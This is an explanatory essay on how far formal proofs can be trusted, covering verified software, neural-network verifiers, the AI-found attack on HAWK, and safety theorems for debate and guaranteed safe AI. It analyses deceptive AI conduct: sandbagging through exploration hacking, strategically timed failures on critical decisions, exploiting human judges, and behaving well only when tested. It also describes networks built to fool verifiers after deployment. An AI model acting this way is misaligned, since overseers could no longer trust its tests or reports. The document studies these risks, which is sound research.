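Verifying only the design gives less protection. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent, has a formal specification, but most programmers implement it by hand. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by the testing software company Antithesis, argues that the specification prevents many bugs but that the finished code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the 16 bugs support it.

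AI has since made formal proofs much easier to produce. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, expects even casual programming projects to adopt full formal models, which used to take too much work. This should shrink the unverified parts of systems, where most of the known bugs were, but it helps less with errors in specifications. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that the value of a Lean proof depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and checking that often takes a human expert. The 2011 and 2017 studies also examined proofs by specialists who had long thought about their specifications, so their low bug counts may not carry over to proofs that AI produces in bulk.

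### Neural network verifiers

The usual property to verify for an image classifier is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters its label. Let f_j(x) be the network's score for label j on image x, and let c be the label with the highest score. The network is robust at x if

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for each pixel i

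Testing cannot establish this. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if each pixel can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 10^374 images to try.

Many neural networks are built from units that compute max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear, and verification becomes a set of linear programs. If the verifier cannot determine in advance whether k of the units are on or off, it may have to check 2^k combinations.

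Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding such properties is NP-hard. One can see why by turning a SAT formula into a network. Represent true as 1 and false as 0. The clause C ∨ F becomes

1 − max(1 − C − F, 0)

which is 1 if at least one of the two is true and 0 if neither is. For a negated variable, use 1 − C in place of C. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so for each variable the network also adds max(C − ½, 0) + max(½ − C, 0), which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. With m clauses and n variables, the total can reach m + n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide whether the total stays below m + n/2 could therefore solve SAT.

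As with SAT, this does not mean that the networks people want to verify are hard. Verifiers now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, for small values of ε. To do so, they often use incomplete methods, which replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one and therefore sometimes cannot reach an answer. A complete verifier eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample.

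### Proofs over real numbers on machines that round

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. The 32-bit format common in neural networks stores 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 16,777,217. On such a machine,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

instead of 1. If a network contains this calculation and uses the result to choose between two labels, a proof in exact arithmetic can certify one label while the running network outputs the other.

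Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this gap in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a network already trained in the ordinary way, they efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they change a label only where two scores are almost equal. Few images will have scores that close by chance, but an attacker can search for one that does.

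Jia and Rinard concluded that verifiers must model rounding accurately or allow a safe margin for it. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that a common way of doing this is not enough. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors and compute bounds that contain the exact output, but the deployed network's output can still fall outside those bounds. That output can also depend on the machine. If a processor adds the three numbers above in a different order, (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1, it gets 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave differently after deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

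### "Secure if this problem is hard"

A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody has proved outright that any such scheme is secure, because that would also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead prove a reduction, which converts any program that forges signatures into one that solves a certain mathematical problem. If the problem is hard, so is forgery. The problem's hardness is itself an assumption, based on failed attempts to solve it.

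An asymptotic security theorem states that, as keys get longer, the success rate of any polynomial-time attacker shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. A concrete security theorem gives numbers for a particular key size, such as a limit on the success rate of an attacker who takes at most t steps and sees at most q signatures. The difference matters because an asymptotic theorem is consistent with both an attack that takes 2^n steps and one that takes 2^(n/2). For n = 128, improving an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64 would bring it within reach of a rich organization.

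### What the designers of HAWK had proved

HAWK was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signature schemes that resist quantum computers. Its secret key amounts to a list of vectors with whole-number entries, and its public key gives their lengths and the angles between them. For the two vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), the public key would contain the squared lengths 5 and 2 and the product 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. Trial and error is enough to find vectors that fit these numbers. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 vectors with 1,024 entries each. Finding vectors that fit its public key is a case of the module lattice isomorphism problem, and anyone who finds them can sign messages as the owner.

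The specification *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) proves that forgery reduces to the "one more shortest vector problem," in which an attacker receives a supply of short vectors and has to find a new one. The reduction loses at most a factor of about 1,000 in the attacker's effort, assuming that the scheme's hash function is perfectly random and that its random values are somewhat longer than the ones HAWK uses.

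This theorem gave no assurance for the real key sizes, because the underlying problem is trivial at those sizes. One of the vectors described by the public key is already short enough to count as a solution. Bos and colleagues disclosed this and called their reduction "vacuous" for these parameters. Longer keys would have fixed it, but they wanted short keys, and nobody knew how to turn the easy solution into a forgery. They used the theorem as evidence that the design was sound and chose the key sizes based on experiments.

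Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, recount that other researchers had already found a symmetry in 2024 that solved the problem's original version. HAWK's designers then redefined the problem to exclude solutions from this symmetry. Saarinen comments that the proofs became more rigorous over time while the "concrete hardness foundation became less clean."

In practice, HAWK's security depended on how much computation it would take to recover a secret key. The designers measured this in experiments with up to roughly 260 dimensions and extrapolated to 1,024 and 2,048. The extrapolation assumed that attackers had no better method than the general-purpose one in the experiments.

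### The attack of July 2026

Van Gent and Pulles, one of whom belonged to the HAWK team, had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve the scheme's security bits, the exponent in the amount of computation an attack needs, but they did not know how to find such a symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

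HAWK's keys consist of polynomials in a variable X. Write the secret key as a matrix B, and let τ(B) be the same matrix with X replaced by −X, which flips the sign of every odd power. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that the matrix

V = B^(−1)·τ(B)

is a shortest vector of a lattice (a regular grid of points) that anyone can compute from the public key. The attacker finds V by solving shortest-vector problems, and then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to get from V to a working secret key. The earlier attack also had to solve shortest-vector problems, but in more dimensions. HAWK-256 in the table is a small version that the designers published as a target for attacks.

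| Version | Dimensions, earlier attack | Dimensions, new attack | Cost, earlier attack | Cost, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size. The dimensions did roughly halve, but the exponents of the computation required fell by less, 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. The HAWK-256 break doesn't depend on the analysis, because Straznickas and Weis ran the attack and recovered a key within hours on one server.

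The attack still takes exponential time, so an asymptotic security theorem would still hold, and 2^108 operations are far beyond any computer. But HAWK-512 no longer meets its concrete target, which was to be as hard to break as the standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key. NIST puts that at about 2^143 operations. HAWK-1024 still exceeds that figure, but its signatures take 1,221 bytes instead of 555, and compactness was one of HAWK's main attractions. The designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn.

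The attack bypassed the proof about forgery, without exposing an error in it, by targeting key recovery, whose difficulty the designers had only estimated. Attackers' claims rest on assumptions too. In June 2026 another team had conjectured a polynomial-time attack on HAWK, based on four unproved rules of thumb. Saarinen implemented it with the help of AI. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. Those 51 attempts were too few to show that the success rate had fallen, since even an unchanged rate would probably have produced no success. But a quantity that governs the number of attempts rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, which is hard to reconcile with polynomial time. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth rule, and a member of the team later accepted that one of the rules was invalid.

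Users could have learned beforehand from the specification that the reduction was vacuous at the real key sizes. The specification also listed the relative newness of the lattice problem as a limitation, and in May 2026 NIST asked for more analysis of that problem in particular. The proofs and accompanying documents thus directed reviewers to the right problem. But reviewers could test the assumption only by attacking it, and in two years of review, experts had missed a symmetry that the AI model found in 60 hours, mostly with known techniques.

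## Theorems offered for AI safety and what they assume

AI safety researchers now offer worst-case and asymptotic theorems as reasons to trust advanced AI systems. Unlike the theorems about sorting and linear programming, these have no long record of use to compare with measurements. But anyone can put numbers into their formulas and ask whether their preconditions hold for the systems developers train.

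### Asymptotic guarantees

In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team starts with honesty as the specification because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm.

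The team prefers this approach to experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and to full formal verification, which may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee would cover future models without requiring a proof about any particular set of weights.

Such a guarantee would be one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team's example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. A developer would have to defend four claims:

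- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems behave similarly after deployment.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

A theorem about debate supports only the claim about rewards. It describes the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, but training may not reach that equilibrium. A model could cause this by exploration hacking, that is, avoiding its best answers during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Learning theory can prove that training gets close to the optimum, but, as UK AISI acknowledges, "only if everything is convex." A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill from any point leads to the bottom, but a neural network's loss has many valleys. KataGo's training, for example, ended far from the unexploitable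 strategy that idealized self-play reaches.

### A small error rate over a million decisions

Even if training converges, the usual guarantee is that the system errs in at most a small fraction ε of cases. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 100 of which are critical, meaning that a single error would be a disaster. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee permits 1,000 errors. If they occur at random, the chance that at least one falls on a critical decision is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the system can choose when to fail, it can fail on all 100 critical decisions and still meet the guarantee, because it is right 99.99% of the time.

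| Error rate ε | Errors permitted | Chance of a disaster, random errors | Critical decisions lost, strategic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |

Spot checks would not reliably reveal the difference. If a system failed on exactly the 100 critical decisions, a random sample of 1,000 decisions would miss all the failures about 90% of the time.

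UK AISI acknowledges this problem in *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems. Standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls them. *Learning Theory* also notes that continued training during deployment limits only the average error, and that average-case arguments offer little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. One partial remedy is to average over many outputs so that no single one is decisive. This could work for estimating a risk, but not for an agent's one-time actions, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

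### What debate can decide in theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a judge could evaluate answers too complex to check directly, because each debater would point out the flaws in the other's argument.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that with optimal play, a judge with polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃, and so on, that makes a formula true. With 100 true-or-false variables there are about 10^30 assignments. In a debate, one side chooses the odd-numbered variables and the other the even-numbered ones, so after 100 moves the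 judge has to check only one assignment. With optimal play, the first side wins exactly when the answer is yes.

This result assumes optimal play, and finding the best move may take exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original definition of debate limits the judge's running time but not the debaters'. Its protocol requires an honest debater to win in polynomial time against any opponent, however powerful, but it also requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that this last requirement excludes many cases where an AI system can find a good strategy efficiently but no transcript of manageable length would let a person verify it.

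### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters of limited power also face the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts, one of which must be wrong, but nobody can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. The opponent can quickly show that x is not prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, which does not need to find a factor. But to win, the opponent has to pick the range that contains a factor, then the right tenth of that range, and so on about 300 times. Guessing would succeed about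 once in 10^300 attempts.

In their solution, prover-estimator debate, the prover still splits the claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, only assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a person judges the last one. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. If one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so the prover gains little by obfuscating.

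### The stability assumption

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has probability at most p of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ·p of changing. Suppose an argument concludes that most of 99 studies support a drug. If two-thirds support it, about a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one error reverses the majority and ρ is 50. An argument whose 99 steps must all be correct has a ρ of 99. The false proof that x is prime also has this form, because every range must be free of factors.

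Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement where human judgments are fuzzy. They need it only for usefulness, because a prover with an unstable argument loses on average whether it is honest or dishonest. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point, such as a misreading of the question that makes every later step wrong.

The theorem also allows the estimator a great deal of computation. If each claim splits into q parts, the debate has d rounds and the question is n bits long, the estimator's size is on the order of

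q·2^(3q)·n·d²·ρ^(2(d+1))/ε²

steps, each of which may consult the prover's model. The prover then answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. For ten parts, five rounds, 1,000 bits, ρ = 4, a target of 95% and a hidden constant of 1, that is about 4.5 × 10^25 steps. The full argument would have only 100,000 elementary pieces, so checking all of them would be far cheaper. (This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need much less.)

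An earlier preprint is a rare case in which the main theorem itself was wrong, and not just an inference from it. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the separate probability of each part. Three of the current coauthors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected text is dated July 2026.

### A cheaper protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems more simply. The first debater splits the claim into parts and states which are true. The second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate, or picks a part at random with suitable probabilities. If the first debater falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported. A study picked at random from the supposedly favorable ones therefore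 has at least a one-in-four chance of being misreported. The second debater does not need to know where the flaw is, so obfuscation no longer helps the first debater.

Over d rounds, the chance of ending at a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, so a small multiple of ρ^d debates is enough to make catching a lie likely. The last column gives the number of five-round debates needed for a 99% chance of catching a lie.

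| Structure of each argument | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 studies agree | 4 | about 4,700 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | about 1.4 billion |
| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | about 44 billion |

This guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can ask for human judgments but assumes nothing about how people reach them. Unlike most lower bounds, this one applies to each individual problem, so even a typical problem can't be substantially easier than its own ρ suggests.

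All these theorems treat the judge's answer as the truth, but people make systematic mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another list of open problems, calls this "a major problem" for debate and considers every protocol up to 2025 insufficient in some way. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) offers an alternative in which a single AI system proves its answers to a verifier, but it also relies on an outside source of judgments.

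### Experiments with debate

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but found mixed results on other tasks. Li and colleagues also mention a training method for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

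These results support the general idea of debate but provide little evidence about whether the theorems' preconditions hold, because the 2024 experiments used simpler protocols and did not measure ρ for the arguments involved. In 2025 UK AISI still listed as open questions whether instability is a problem in practice and whether prover-estimator debate works with people or current models. Researchers could investigate both now by introducing small errors into parts of real arguments and counting how often the conclusion changes.

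### "Do what I want"

A more basic objection, which Aaronson raises in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), is that nobody has a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice and will do what I want." He recalls that OpenAI's alignment team hoped to use famous theorems about how a weak verifier can check a powerful but untrustworthy prover. All of those theorems need a mathematical statement to verify, and Aaronson suggests that finding one is about 90% of the problem.

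Debate uses a person's judgment instead of a written statement. The question becomes what the judge would conclude about each elementary part. This has a definite answer, but the answer may differ from what people want. Nayebi also points out that IP = PSPACE, one of the best known of these theorems, no longer holds in general once the computation can consult a black box such as human judgment.

Aaronson still wants theorems, because methods that work only empirically might fail against a superintelligence. The missing theorems would have to predict how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, because any model that a reputable company releases will already have behaved well in tests. Generalization bounds do not predict this, since they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

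### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to hold powerful AI systems to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model.

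For example, suppose the water level in a tank rises by at most 2 centimeters a minute in the world model, and the specification requires it to stay below 300 centimeters. A controller checks the level every minute and closes the valve at 290 or above. In the model, the level can never exceed 292, so the controller meets the specification. But if a storm can add 20 centimeters in a minute, the tank may overflow even though the proof is still valid in the model.

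Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI system that talks to people or writes software for them, because the model would have to predict what people do with the output. Supporters reply that a model can be conservative instead of exact. For example, it can allow for every rate of flow up to a generous limit, or the proof can establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also propose starting in areas where engineers already have good models, and using AI to help write the models and proofs.

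The reply is convincing for tanks and power grids. For a general assistant, though, a model that included everything people might do would probably rule out most useful actions. Verified software also gives reason for doubt, since even CompCert's model of a processor was incomplete. AI can make proofs easier to produce, but that does not make the world model they rely on more accurate.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI program. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the use of such systems in society. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still listed the program as open.

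### A trilemma for certifying alignment

Other theorems set limits on what any safety method can achieve. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for deciding whether an AI system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable all at once if alignment concerns behavior on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never approves a misaligned system, a complete one approves every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

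One argument uses known hardness results. Verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, and Rice's theorem implies that no verification procedure always gives the right answer for systems that can run arbitrary programs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

The other argument is that a procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Suppose a system receives a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

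Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the finite-testing argument assumes that the verifier learns only from the system's outputs. A verifier that could read θ would only need to compare it with 0.05. Similarly, a proof that a sorting program is correct covers infinitely many lists without testing any of them, as Agarwal notes in the introduction. The finite-testing argument therefore limits tests of a system from outside, and only the NP-hardness argument limits a verifier that can inspect the weights.

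Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained so that its output would be at least 0.5 throughout a certain square. A fast, sound verifier certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but could not certify 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it shows only the weakness of one verification method. An exact check would need at most 529 tiny linear programs, because the hidden units correspond to 32 lines that divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. It is also unclear whether the property held in the whole square, because the network was right at only 95% of the test points.

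### Systems designed to be checkable

Even if checking is hard in the worst case over all systems, it can still be easy for a system designed to be checked. A developer needs only one good system that a sound procedure accepts, not a procedure that recognizes every aligned system. Programmers already work this way with type checkers, which in many languages reject some harmless programs, by rewriting their code until it passes. Chip designers may do the same with designs that a SAT solver cannot handle. Giving up completeness means more work and the loss of some usable designs, but it does not let a dangerous system through.

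The impossibility results are more relevant to the models that companies build. Training produces a language model's weights, and nobody arranges them to make verification easy, so a developer who looks for a certificate after training has no reason to expect an easy case. NP-hardness does not settle whether a system can be both checkable and competitive, which is an open engineering question.

These objections don't undermine Agarwal's practical advice that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties the claim gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

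### The cost of agreement

Nayebi treats alignment as a communication problem. N people and AI systems exchange messages about M tasks, each with at most D possible states. They have to agree, to within ε and with an overall failure probability of at most δ, on how good the outcome of each task is likely to be. They are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, but may start with different beliefs. Nayebi proves that they need at most on the order of

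M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For one person, one AI system, one task and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is about 10,000, ignoring constants. But if 100 yes-or-no facts describe the state, D is 2^100, or about 10^30, and the first term makes the total hopeless. Aaronson had shown earlier that two parties with the same initial beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however large D is. Nearly all the cost therefore comes from the difference in initial beliefs.

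An upper bound cannot show that agreement is difficult, so Nayebi also proves lower bounds. The lower bound that covers every protocol grows with the number of tasks and agents, and the bounds that grow with D cover only narrower classes of protocol.

Nayebi calls this a best-case scenario because real agents are less rational and their messages less clear. That is true of the agents, but the theorem allows worst-case beliefs and objectives, which can vary arbitrarily from one state to the next, as if a person had a separate opinion about each of 10^30 situations. By contrast, the instruction "don't delete my files" covers an enormous number of states in four words. Nayebi also suggests strategies that avoid the explosion in the number of states. The theorem is best read as a reason to look for structured objectives like that instruction, since arbitrary ones are intractable.

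### Finite steps in real training runs

Some advocates of safety theorems defend idealized assumptions by pointing to algorithm theory, which also assumes idealized computers but works on real ones after small corrections. Skeptics reply with a hypothetical case in which a team proves that its training process produces a safe system, but the proof assumes infinitely small training steps. The real run takes finite steps, and at a point where training could go either way, they lead it to an unsafe system. Rounding errors, or a contractor who runs the training stages in the wrong order, could have the same effect.

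Finite steps can do this even with a single weight. The loss (w² − 1)²/4 has two lowest points, at w = 1 and w = −1. With infinitely small steps, training that starts at w = 2 ends at 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the first step goes from 2 to −0.4, and training ends at −1. A proof about the solution at 1 would not apply to the model that this training produces.

The evidence supports each side on different problems. Idealized step counts predicted real performance well for sorting but poorly for large heaps. The edge of stability supports the skeptics on the kind of theorem they had in mind, because the step size there changes the path training takes.

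The advocates' best answer is to start with weak assumptions, test them, and add stronger theorems only after the tests succeed. This resembles the by-the-book analysis of the simplex method. But it requires time for many rounds of testing, and advocates think theorems matter most if AI improves so suddenly that developers get only one attempt. Some skeptics conclude that arranging for more attempts should be the priority.

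### Adversaria and Basinland

Whether average-case guarantees are enough depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, written mainly by Edmund Lau from a talk that Irving gave in October 2025, describes two possible worlds. In one, called Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a solution has to withstand the worst case. Partial solutions are dangerous in this world because they create false confidence.

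In Basinland, alignment is difficult but nothing is working against it. Training has many basins of attraction, regions from which it tends toward the same kind of behavior. If developers get close enough to a good basin, further training and help from AI systems can complete the alignment. Some errors are tolerable, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

The two worlds correspond to the last two columns of the table on error rates. In Basinland, an ε of one in 100,000 leaves a 0.1% chance of a disaster over a million decisions, and better training can reduce that chance further. In Adversaria, the same theorem permits ten disasters. Irving does not claim to know which world is real, and thinks the answer may depend on how people train and deploy AI systems.

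Behavioral tests may not settle the matter, because a system that chose its failures would have reason to behave well whenever it recognized a test. Irving therefore favors methods that would be useful in either case, such as interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. He also wants more deliberately oversimplified models, or "spherical cows", provided that researchers then check whether the results hold in real training.
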